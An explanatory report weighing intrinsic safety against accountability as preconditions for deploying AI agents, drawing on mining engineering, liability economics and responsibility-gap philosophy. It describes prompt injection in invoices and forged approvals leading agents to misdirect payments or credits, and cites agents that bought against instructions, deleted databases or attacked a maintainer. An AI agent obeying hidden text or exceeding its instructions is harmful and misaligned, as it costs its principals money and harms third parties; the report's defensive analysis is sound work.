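# Accountability or intrinsic safety as the condition for deploying autonomous AI agents

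## What intrinsic safety and accountability mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending payments or changing files, and not only by producing text. Companies usually build one by connecting a large language model to software tools, such as a mailbox or a bank's payment interface. Some of an agent's actions are consequential, meaning they can harm someone's finances, rights, health or safety. A regulator or company can ask for two kinds of assurance before it lets an agent take such actions. The first is intrinsic safety, which means that the agent and its technical setup make harm unlikely or impossible, regardless of who would have to answer for it. The second is accountability, which means that some person or organisation will have to answer for the harm if it happens. The accountability infrastructure consists of the identities,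 records, liability rules, insurance and reporting duties that tie an agent's actions to that person or organisation.

### An agent that pays a false invoice

Suppose a construction company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the week's invoices, picks out the supplier, the amount and the bank account, and schedules the payments. A fraudster sends an invoice that looks like one from the company's regular cement supplier. In the file, the fraudster has hidden text saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent uses that number and pays the fraudster $40,000.

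The trick is a prompt injection, which is text hidden in material an agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes almost exactly this attack and says employees cannot be relied on to check invoice details at scale. Human staff fall for the same fraud without any hidden text. *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), from ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, describes how an Australian construction firm paid AU$900,000 in 2024 on an invoice sent from a supplier's genuine email address, after criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) records two active campaigns in which instructions hidden in websites led agents to make unauthorised payments.

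*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the invoice version on an open-source banking assistant. An automated attack tool wrote a note into an invoice from a legitimate vendor, and a user then asked the assistant to help pay the bill. In one run, the assistant picked the attacker, "Alice", as the payee and filled in a payment method. It then asked the user to confirm, as its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) required. No payment went through in any of the twelve runs, three for each of four attack tools. But the test ended at the confirmation request, with nobody to answer it, so it cannot show whether a busy clerk would have approved the payment.

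Intrinsic safety works mostly before the money moves. Training can make the model more likely to treat the hidden line as suspicious content and less likely to treat it as an order. The payment software can also refuse any account that is not on a list of checked suppliers, which blocks the payment even if the agent makes a mistake. An adviser in Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* recommends similar controls for human staff, urging companies to keep the vendor list small and to confirm that a vendor is real before adding it. An ordinary permission check would not have helped because, as Eftsure explains in *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, an agent authorized to release payments passes the check. Eftsure sells payment checks, so it has an interest in making this point.

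Accountability mostly operates after the harm has occurred. An audit log, which records what the agent did, when, and on whose authority, lets the company find the invoice that carried the instruction. The company can alert its bank, which may still be able to freeze the money. The company still owes the real cement supplier $40,000, and contracts, liability law and insurance then settle who bears the loss of any money the bank cannot recover.

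Stolen payments can often be recovered. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 fraud cases involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026). The share for all payment fraud is probably lower, because these figures cover only cases that reached the team. The Australian firm's bank also recovered most of the firm's money.

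The division between before and after is not exact. A company that expects to bear the loss has a reason to install the supplier list beforehand, and a weekly spending cap that did not stop the first false payment may stop the second.

### Where the term "intrinsic safety" comes from

Engineers used the phrase "intrinsic safety" long before anyone applied it to AI. *Intrinsic Safety Rules OK for Process Instrumentation (Part 1)* (Hutcheon, 1982) traces the technique to mine signalling in Britain after a serious Welsh mine disaster in 1913. Miners signalled along bare wires connected to a battery and a bell. When the wires separated after a signal, they produced a small spark, which could cause an explosion if the air contained enough methane.

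The Colliery Guardian's *Electric Signalling in Mines* (1916) reports tests that R. V. Wheeler and W. M. Thornton carried out for the British Home Office on bells from different makers in a mixture of methane and air. They found that lowering the legal limit on battery voltage, then 25 volts, would have achieved nothing. Some ordinary bells were dangerous at 3 or 4 volts, while bells with anti-sparking devices were safe at 25. Much of the danger came from the bell's magnet coil, which drives up the voltage at the moment the circuit breaks, and a limit on battery voltage did not address this.

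The modern definition keeps that idea. In *A Comparison of U.S. Mining Industry Criteria for Intrinsically Safe Apparatus*, Homce, Waynert and colleagues describe a circuit designed so that no spark or heating can supply enough energy to ignite the surrounding atmosphere, in normal use or under fault conditions. The main alternative is the explosion-proof enclosure, a heavy casing that allows gas to ignite inside it and keeps the explosion from spreading. US examiners test intrinsically safe equipment with up to two simultaneous faults. Rules from the federal mine safety agency (MSHA, 2006) require a circuit to stay safe after one component fails and after any further failures that result from the first. The circuit passes if no ignition occurs during testing.

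Part of this applies well to software. The circuit is safe even when it malfunctions, and an agent can be too. If the payment system cannot send money to an unlisted account, a fraudster who takes complete control of the model still cannot send it there. The lesson of the bells also applies. A seemingly prudent cap of $50,000 per payment would have let the $40,000 through, because the danger in the example was the payee, not the amount.

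Intrinsic safety limits what an agent can do, just as it limits a circuit. Control Design's *Control Safety Can Be Intrinsic* cites engineers at the equipment maker R. Stahl, who say that a circuit can generally be intrinsically safe only if it needs less than one watt. That is enough for measurement and control, but circuits that need more power require another kind of protection. Similarly, nobody can trick an agent that can only read invoices into paying them, but somebody else has to pay them. Many of the agents that companies most want are more like the higher-power circuits, because the capabilities that make them useful also let them do damage.

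The physics behind intrinsic safety does not carry over to payments. A given mixture of gas and air needs a certain amount of energy to ignite, and an engineer can measure that amount and stay below it, but payments have no such threshold. A transfer of $40,000 to a cement supplier and one to a thief can look identical to the software, because the difference lies in facts it may not have. Tests also provide weaker evidence, because an attacker, unlike a gas, can adapt and keep rewriting the invoice until something works. In the run that Zhou and colleagues describe, the attack tool had been given the assistant's confirmation rule as part of its objective, but the note it wrote did not address the rule. A better note might have dealt with it. Twelve runs without a payment therefore support a much weaker conclusion than a series of circuit tests without an ignition.

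### Inside the agent and around it

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes system-level interventions from agent infrastructure, and much of the later discussion builds on this distinction. System-level interventions act on the AI system itself to shape its behaviour, for example through further training, prompting or filtering of training data. Agent infrastructure consists of technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that mediate how they interact with and affect their surroundings. Chan and colleagues compare agents to drivers: driver training is a system-level intervention, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and camera-enforced speed limits are infrastructure. They consider the two approaches complementary in many cases.

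The comparison helps, but it draws a different distinction from the one between intrinsic safety and accountability. Roundabouts and speed cameras are both infrastructure, but only the camera depends on holding someone to account. A roundabout slows a driver whether or not the car has a number plate. A speed camera does nothing at the moment of speeding, and works because the authorities can trace the plate and send a fine.

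Intrinsic safety has two parts, trained safety and enforced limits. Trained safety is the model's learned behaviour, such as recognising the hidden line in the invoice and declining to act on it. Enforced limits are controls outside the model, such as permissions, spending caps and isolation from other systems. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) states that training makes unsafe actions less likely but, because language models are probabilistic, cannot guarantee that an agent will never break a particular rule. Conventional software checks can guarantee this for the rules they cover.

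A limit that exists only as text belongs with trained safety, however firm its wording, because it works only if the model follows it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a test in which a written guideline capped a shop's goodwill credits at $100. Attackers planted forged notes in which managers approved about three times as much. One customer-service agent took the forged approval as overriding the cap and issued the credit, while agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 refused. If the shop's credit system had rejected any amount above $100, the choice of model would not have mattered. The banking assistant's confirmation request has the same weakness if only a sentence in the system prompt requires it.

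Other writers define "intrinsic" more narrowly. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for security tests, uses "intrinsic safety" only for the model's own decisions. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, likewise contrast intrinsic guardrails, which shape what a model is disposed to do, with external ones, which limit what the agent can do. Mining engineers use the term in nearly the opposite way, for safety that comes from limiting what the equipment can do. The wider meaning, which covers both the model and the limits around it, is the one that matches the regulator's question of whether harm is unlikely or impossible.

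Enforced limits are hard to classify because they prevent harm directly, as a safe circuit does, but sit outside the agent, as infrastructure does. Chan and colleagues define an agent as the model plus basic components such as its memory, and treat the tools it uses as part of its environment, so a restriction built into a payment tool counts as infrastructure. They also explicitly list oversight layers as infrastructure. These systems detect when an agent's action needs attention and let a person or a trusted program reject it.

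From here on, this report classifies controls by how they reduce harm, regardless of where the software sits. A control is an enforced limit, and part of intrinsic safety, if it would still work when nobody could ever be identified or held responsible. Controls that work by holding someone responsible are accountability infrastructure.

| Control in the supplier example | Place in the scheme of Chan and colleagues | Classification used here |
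|---|---|---|
| Training the model to disregard orders found in invoices | System-level intervention | Trained safety |
| A sentence in the system prompt: confirm before paying | System-level intervention | Trained safety |
| Payment software that rejects unlisted accounts | Infrastructure, by their definition | Enforced limit |
| A manager's approval, without which no new account works | Infrastructure (oversight layer) | Enforced limit |
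| The stored record of who approved | Infrastructure (a function of the oversight layer) | Accountability infrastructure |
| A register linking the agent to the company | Infrastructure (identity binding) | Accountability infrastructure |
| Recovery of money already paid out | Infrastructure (rollback) | Accountability infrastructure |
| Liability law | Outside the definition | Accountability infrastructure |

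Cancelling a pending payment in the table would count as an enforced limit, since nobody has lost anything yet. Once the money has gone, getting it back means taking it from someone, which is a form of compensation. The manager's approval is a limit that depends on accountability, because a manager who will never be questioned about an approval may stop reading what is on the screen. Chan and colleagues warn that people ignore such alerts when they come too often.

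Who controls a limit also matters. Hyland-Wood and colleagues separate guardrails in the model, guardrails around a single agent, and guardrails at the point where one agent's action takes effect on another. Whoever runs the agent controls the first two kinds and can switch them off. The researchers designed the protocol they test for the third kind, so they are not neutral, but their observation holds in the supplier example, where the company can delete its own list of checked accounts but not a check that its bank performs.

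### Who answers, and for what

An agent has a developer, a deployer and a principal, though one party can fill more than one of these roles. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent, and the model and the agent may come from different companies. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts; Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) call this the "ultimate legal person" behind it. In the supplier example, the construction company is both deployer and principal. When a shopping service runs an agent for its customers, the service is the deployer and each customer is a principal, and their interests can diverge when a purchase goes wrong.

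Accountability, for its part, bundles together four things that a law or a contract can supply separately: being identified, explaining, being sanctioned and compensating.

The first step is identification. Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person, either openly or through a register that only authorised parties can consult. Chan and colleagues compare it to a licence plate. It helps rather little in the supplier example, because everyone knows whose agent made the payment. They don't know who the fraudster is, and a register of agents does not contain the fraudster's name.

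Explaining means showing what happened and on whose authority. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. Google's payment protocol for agents partly closes that gap with signed records of what the user approved. But *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on that protocol, points out that the signatures protect the execution of a payment but not the agent's reasoning. The false invoice could therefore produce a payment whose signatures are all valid.

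A sanction is a consequence imposed for the harm, such as a fine, a lost licence or a dismissal, while compensation makes up for the victim's loss. A fine paid to the state punishes the company but does not compensate the supplier. Compensation is also possible without a sanction. *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes no-fault schemes that would compensate people harmed by agents without assigning blame to anyone.

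Having the early parts of accountability does not guarantee the later ones. Luitel notes that Google's protocol does not determine who bears the loss, and Chan and colleagues say the same of identity binding. Even a court judgment may not compensate the victims. If a small software firm built the agent and a court orders it to repay $40 million to a thousand defrauded customers, the firm may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court could award and so is only partly deterred by them. The customers would then know who had harmed them and how, but would not be fully repaid.

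## The arguments for requiring one before the other

The disagreement is about which assurance a regulator should require before an agent starts work and which can come later. Hardly anyone in this debate would deploy an agent without both safeguards and someone answerable for it. People who put accountability first mostly doubt that anyone can establish an agent's safety in advance, while those who put safety first mostly doubt that an inquiry after the harm will repair it or hold the right person responsible.

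### The case for accountability first

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known argument in March 2024, in the essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that nobody can make a model safe by working on the model alone, because whether an output does harm usually depends on how someone uses it, and the model has no information about that use. A phishing email, which tricks its recipient into opening a harmful link, may say only that a project has an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker leaves out of the prompt. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Safety engineers hold a similar view. *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, for example, treats safety as a property of the whole system, "inherently sensitive to its context".

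Narayanan and Kapoor argue for accountability on the grounds that misuse is easier to detect afterwards than to prevent inside the model. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at the attack that followed, whereas the model has to judge each request as it arrives. They would therefore require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

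Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives a good reason not to rely on trained safety alone, but it supports accountability less than it first appears to, because it leaves open whether limits or accountability should come next. The defences they recommend most strongly, email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, are enforced limits that would work even if nobody ever identified the sender. They also concede that accountability is harder if safety is not a property of the model. If it were, a developer would be liable when its guarantee failed and not otherwise. Without that dividing line, they write, the question of responsibility is "extremely messy".

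The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They want models to refuse to produce sexual abuse images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and they say their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. That exception matters a great deal for agents. A construction company, unlike a phisher, wants the model to have the context and can give its payment agent the list of checked suppliers. Their argument is strongest for a general-purpose model sold to strangers and much weaker for an agent with one known job.

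Alan Chan, who led the work on agent infrastructure, gives a different reason in the talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*. Training may not carry over to long tasks in situations that developers could not foresee, and competition may push companies to release agents before they are safe enough. He concludes that some deployed agents will be unsafe and that society needs a backup. An agent has to act to do harm, for instance by contacting a victim or moving money, so the people and websites it deals with can provide that backup by refusing to interact with it. A website could turn away any agent without a valid ID, and the ID would help trace the agent to the person who authorised it.

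However, a backup does not have to come first, and Chan calls work on the agent's own behaviour "an important and necessary part of the portfolio". Competition is a problem for both demands, because a developer that cuts safety testing to release sooner has the same reason to cut identity systems. Chan suggests that websites could enforce IDs by adapting their bot-blocking software, but treats enforcement as an open question. Accountability has one practical advantage, which is that a website can check an ID instantly but cannot tell how well a stranger trained an agent.

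Economists and lawyers have an argument for accountability that does not depend on doubts about training. A deployer knows its own work, and what each safeguard would cost, better than a regulator does. If the deployer must pay for any harm, it will buy a safeguard whenever the safeguard costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. The regulator can then leave the choice of safeguards to the deployer and concentrate on placing liability on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which lawyers call the least-cost avoider. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comparison by the corporate-law scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel to bank robbery, which the law deters with penalties rather than by having everyone who enters a bank searched.

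Banks rely on vaults as well as laws against robbery, because penalties do little to deter a robber who expects to escape. Penalties also do little to deter a company that couldn't pay the damages, a case economists have modelled formally. Even when liability does make people more careful, they disagree about whether the effect is good. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade on their own account, warns that people who bear full liability for an agent will control it tightly and so limit its potential. A regulator worried about harm would probably welcome that control.

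### The case for safety first

Compensation cannot restore a life, and it often cannot restore a reputation or the secrecy of leaked information. If accountability operates mainly after the harm, it comes too late in these cases, so prevention has to come first. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that agents already delete databases, advise patients and generate legal documents, and that nobody can simply take back a wrong output. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) apply the same reasoning to the state in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. They want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them government power. Accountability after the fact could fail here because an official who uses agents to break the law may also control the people who would investigate.

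Defenders of accountability can answer that the prospect of paying damages gives people a reason to prevent harm. A hospital that would owe large damages for a death, for example, has good reason to test its agent. This answer is sound where the damages are large enough and a court can still impose them, which is in doubt in the government case. On the other side, the argument from irreversibility applies to only some of what agents do, since some harms can be undone. A bank, for example, can often freeze a stolen payment. The argument supports putting safety first for actions whose harm can't be reversed, but gives little reason to do so for the rest.

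The speed and number of agents are a second reason for prevention. Suppose a payments company runs the invoice agent for 2,000 builders, and the same hidden text works on every copy. The fraudster takes $40,000 from each builder, or $80 million in total, perhaps before the first unpaid cement supplier complains. Kolt expects agents that work at superhuman speed and scale to be costly to monitor. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that legislators did not design existing laws for small decisions made by billions of agents, and that large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get around the rules against market manipulation.

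Yet speed is a bigger obstacle to live supervision than to a later inquiry. Software can log every step, and the company that runs all 2,000 copies can correct them all once it finds the flaw. That would spare the builders who have not yet paid, but it would not recover money already lost. A daily cap on how many new accounts the system may pay would help more, because it would limit losses until somebody noticed. The argument from speed therefore supports enforced limits more than trained safety, which could fail in every copy at once.

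Requiring a named human to be accountable can also put the blame on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on the nearest operator, who had little control over the system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

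In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in Volvo safety features were off whenever that software was driving. Elish finds a related pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. The pilots made serious errors, but two of them had spent most of their careers monitoring automation and had little practice flying without it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly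 if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so on paper only the pilots could have failed.

For agents, the equivalent is a clerk who has to approve hundreds of payments an hour. Punishing that clerk would not make the next payment safer, and it might spare the company from redesigning the system. This is a serious objection to holding just anyone accountable, but a weaker one to accountability itself. Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Elish's subject is also public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, rather than liability law. The obvious remedy for misplaced blame is to hold accountable whoever chose the design and the workload.

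The last argument on this side is that nobody can punish an agent. Adam Schiavi, a physician and bioethicist, writes in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* that an agent can simulate regret but "cannot truly bear sanction". *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners, even though the people around them often treat the owner as responsible. A programmer could give an agent its own money to lose, but Kolt warns that this might backfire by giving the agent a conflict of interest with its principal. Kolt adds that agents often cause harm through incompetence, which incentives would not fix.

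The usual answer is that sanctions are meant for the company behind the agent, so a fine only has to deter the people who decide where to use it. This works for a company that does not want the harm, but much less well for a principal who does and expects to get away with it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) base their case in *Law-Following AI* on this weakness. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, assumes that a human agent must obey the law and will answer personally for breaking it. A bookkeeper whose employer orders a forged invoice may refuse, if only from fear of prison. An AI agent has no such fear, so an employer who uses one avoids an obstacle that the law had taken for granted. O'Keefe and colleagues would restore that obstacle by designing agents that, in the summary given by *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), reject illegal actions even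 when these serve their principals.

This seems to be the best argument for trained safety, because an enforced limit does little when the person who sets the limits is the wrongdoer. A drawback is that perfect compliance may be socially undesirable even if it becomes feasible for AI systems, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* notes. The argument also depends on whether training can reliably produce such refusals, which experiments would have to show.

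### Whether anyone can fairly be held responsible

Accountability assumes that someone deserves to answer for what an agent does. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that for some machines there is no such person. We can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, and control requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose otherwise. The operator of an ordinary machine answers for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so neither can predict what it will do.

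Matthias gives the example of an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the elevator had altered its own settings since installation. Better engineering would not remove the problem, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Society can give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap". A language-model agent raises the same difficulty even if it does not retrain itself after deployment, because it acts on emails, invoices and web pages that its developer has never seen.

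Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the argument is much stronger for moral responsibility. The law regularly makes people pay for things they did not control. An employer owes damages for an employee's careless driving on the job, even if the employer could not have prevented it. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning of the dangers. That shifts responsibility from the particular mistake to the earlier decision to sell or deploy, which somebody did control.

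Medsker and Virmani explain the similar but newer idea of an "accountability vacuum" differently. They attribute it to three causes: no single actor controls the whole chain of events, agents act faster than people can intervene, and laws written for sequential human decisions leave gaps. They reject the machine's autonomy as an explanation for a failure. When an agent deletes a company's live database, people have defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment. To an engineer, "autonomous" means only that the system runs without a prompt at each step, and they think companies that use the word to explain a failure draw attention away from those human choices.

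On this account, too many people are responsible, whereas Matthias found no one who was. Having too many is an easier problem, because courts can divide a loss among several defendants. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the responsibility gap for AI agents, observing that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control. But that is a demanding standard, since no employer has complete control over an employee.

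Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, have tried to turn the gap into a theorem. They set four conditions for a fair division of responsibility among individuals:

- Nobody bears responsibility without having contributed to the outcome.
- Nobody bears more than they could foresee.
- At least one member of the group bears a substantial share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

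Tibebu and Shemtaga then consider groups in which people and agents react to one another in a loop. Each agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is the product of how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If the lowest score in the group is Λ, each member of the loop can bear at most a 1 − Λ share of the responsibility. In a loop of n members, the shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 when Λ exceeds 1 − 1/n. With three members and a lowest score of 0.7, the shares total at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that above the threshold, auditing cannot fix this unless the agents become less autonomous.

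The proof holds for the model, but its relevance to regulation depends on its conditions. The result depends mostly on the cap on foresight, which does not exist under strict liability, where a party pays for harm without being at fault. The result also disappears if a group can bear responsibility together, as it can when a court lets the victim recover the full sum from any one of several defendants. It does not apply where there is no feedback loop. An agent that reads an invoice and pays it, without adapting to how a reviewer responds, stays below the theorem's threshold however autonomous it is. The 3,000 groups in the computer experiments were randomly generated, so they confirm the mathematics but do not show how many real deployments are affected. The theorem is a better argument for holding companies jointly responsible than for giving up on accountability.

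Better records help when nobody can assign blame because nobody can reconstruct the events. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a way to trace which agent caused what in such cases, but it cannot settle who ought to pay once the events are clear.

### Whether computers are easier to hold accountable than people

The writer Andy Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that the purpose of accountability is to improve behaviour, and that punishment is only a clumsy means to it. By that standard, Masley considers computers more accountable than people, because companies can watch a computer constantly, take it out of service at once and rewrite it, none of which a decent society would do to a person.

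The main example is Waymo, a self-driving car company, one of whose cars ran over a cat in San Francisco. Masley's rough estimate is that human drivers would have run over 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many of those drivers would have left before anyone read their number plates. A Waymo car has the company's name on it, bad publicity costs the company money, and the company can reprogram its cars.

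Masley's argument is a good reply to the claim that accountability is pointless because an agent can't be punished. But of the four parts of accountability (identifying, explaining, sanctioning and compensating), Masley shows an advantage only in identifying. Masley also adds correction, which protects future victims without helping those already harmed. Reprogramming a car improves its intrinsic safety, even if pressure on its owner prompted the change. One reader of the essay commented that a human driver's explanation of an accident has some basis in what the driver was thinking, while an AI system might produce a plausible story unconnected to its computation.

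The example also depends on Waymo being large, visible and in control of every car. Undark describes an agent at the other extreme, which published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, after Shambaugh rejected code it had submitted. The agent's owner later made contact, but anonymously. Computers are easy to hold accountable when an identifiable company is already responsible for them, and supporters of accountability are asking for that arrangement.

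### Whether the two demands are complements

Many writers call for both accountability and intrinsic safety instead of putting one first. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a single safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, which combines technical, ethical and social assurance in a traceable and accountable way. Singapore's framework for agents, launched in January 2026, also calls for both. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the framework as covering limits on risk, human accountability, technical controls and end-user responsibility.

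Under Schiavi's proposal, every agent would have an "authority envelope" specifying what it may do, to whom and with what data. A publicly named person would authorise the envelope, have an absolute right to stop the agent, and be answerable for it. Each action would be traceable to that person. Without the right to stop the agent, the person would clearly be a moral crumple zone, blamed for actions they could not control. Some of that risk remains, because Schiavi would hold the person answerable when the agent gets outside its envelope, and the right to stop it is little help if they learn of the problem afterwards.

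Accountability and intrinsic safety strengthen each other. A spending cap keeps losses small enough for a company or its insurer to pay, and liability gives the company a reason to keep the cap in place. Chan and colleagues add that certificates could warn other parties not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without a secure connection. The view that regulation should eventually treat accountability and safety as complements is hard to fault.

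A regulator who can enforce only one demand this year needs to know which measure would do more by itself, and the fact that each works better alongside the other does not settle that. Chan and colleagues take no position on priorities, but they point out that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a layer that lets someone review and block an agent's actions is useful to the first company that installs it. A new register of agents would therefore be a poor choice for the regulator's one demand.

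A regulator cannot enforce a safety rule without some company to inspect and penalise, so requiring only safety already involves a little accountability, at least towards the regulator. But a liability rule can work without a list of approved safeguards, which is an advantage when the regulator does not know which safeguard is best.

For the agent that pays invoices, this favours accountability. The regulator could require the deployer to keep an audit log and bear the loss from any mistaken payment. The harm is financial, banks can recover some of the money, and the construction company knows its suppliers far better than a regulator does. A regulator who prescribed a safeguard might well have chosen the $50,000 cap that would have let the false invoice through.

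Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a case that supports requiring intrinsic safety first. A hospital's agents reallocate ventilators based on their own predictions, overriding the physicians' triage protocol, and a patient dies. The developer could not foresee the particular decision, and the physician did not make it. Damages would not help the patient, and the parties might argue about fault for years. If the regulator can make only one demand, it should be that the system cannot move a ventilator without a physician's approval. An inspector can also test that rule by trying to get the system to break it.

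The choice is hardest when a company could not pay for the harm its agent might cause, as with a small firm whose agent handles payments for thousands of customers. Compulsory insurance or, as *The Agent Economy* suggests, collateral posted in advance would make the company's promise to pay credible, but only up to the amount of the policy or deposit. To guard against larger losses, the regulator would still have to limit what the agent can do.

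## What the economics of liability predicts

Economists have compared these two demands since the 1980s, mostly for factories, drivers and power plants, under the names liability and safety regulation. Under liability, a firm pays for harm after causing it, while safety regulation requires the firm to take certain precautions before it may operate. Liability is only one part of accountability, but identities, records and insurance matter in this theory because they make liability work.

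The standard comparison comes from the economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four questions that decide between the two:

- Does the firm or the regulator know more about the risk? If the firm does, that favours liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the firm.
- Could the firm pay for the harm? If not, liability deters it only partly, which favours regulation.
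- Might the firm escape a lawsuit? If so, that also favours regulation.
- Which system costs less to run? The answer is often liability, because courts act only after someone has suffered harm.

### Who knows more about the risk

Under strict liability, which does not depend on fault, a court has to measure only the harm, while a regulator has to work out beforehand what each precaution costs and how much it helps. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that a regulator that cannot tell firms apart can do no better than set one standard that suits the average firm, so low-risk firms spend too much on safety and high-risk firms too little.

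The deployer of an AI agent usually knows best how much harm a mistake could do, while the developer knows most about how often the model makes mistakes, because it tests the model and hears about failures from many customers. Since neither company can judge the risk alone, this division of knowledge favours liability only if both can be held liable.

Shavell also considers a case in which the regulator knows something about the risk that firms do not. Firms that underestimate the risk take too little care, even if they would have to pay for all the harm. A regulator that collects incident reports from competing developers could know something they don't about a new kind of prompt injection that is starting to spread. A specific rule might then do more good than the threat of damages.

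### Why a firm may decline a safeguard worth buying

Inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit both fit into one formula. Suppose a firm spends x a year on safeguards for its agent. The yearly chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises. An accident causes a loss of L to other people, the firm has assets of A, and q is the chance that someone traces the harm to the firm and makes it pay. Under strict liability, the firm chooses x to minimise

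x + p(x) · q · min(L, A)

The last term is the smaller of the loss and the firm's assets, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has. Society bears the whole loss, so it would want the firm to minimise

x + p(x) · L

The two expressions match only if the firm is certain to pay and has enough assets to cover the loss. Otherwise, Shavell shows, it spends too little on care. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), he gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000.

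Suppose a deployer's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a safeguard costing $50,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%. The safeguard would reduce society's expected loss by $100,000 a year, twice its cost. But a firm with $2 million in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so it would save only $20,000 a year and wouldn't buy the safeguard. A rich firm wouldn't buy it either if victims could trace the harm to the firm only 40% of the time. Its expected payment after an accident would be $4 million, so the safeguard would save it only $40,000 a year.

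A firm buys the safeguard once q · min(L, A) reaches $5 million, because 1% of that is $50,000, the safeguard's cost. Limited assets and imperfect tracing can together remove the incentive to buy even when neither would alone. A firm with $8 million would buy the safeguard if victims could always trace the firm, and a rich firm would buy it if victims could trace the firm 60% of the time. A firm with $8 million and a 60% chance of being traced would decline, because its expected payment is only $4.8 million.

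Most accident law uses negligence instead of strict liability, so a firm pays only if it took less care than it should have. If courts regard the $50,000 safeguard as sufficient care, a firm that buys it owes nothing after an accident. Buying it then removes the firm's entire 2% exposure, and the threshold falls to $2.5 million.

| Firm | Expected payment after an accident | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence |
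|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, always traced | $10 million | $100,000 (buys) | $200,000 (buys) |
| Assets of $8 million, traced 60% of the time | $4.8 million | $48,000 (declines) | $96,000 (buys) |
| Rich, traced 40% of the time | $4 million | $40,000 (declines) | $80,000 (buys) |
| Assets of $2 million, always traced | $2 million | $20,000 (declines) | $40,000 (declines) |

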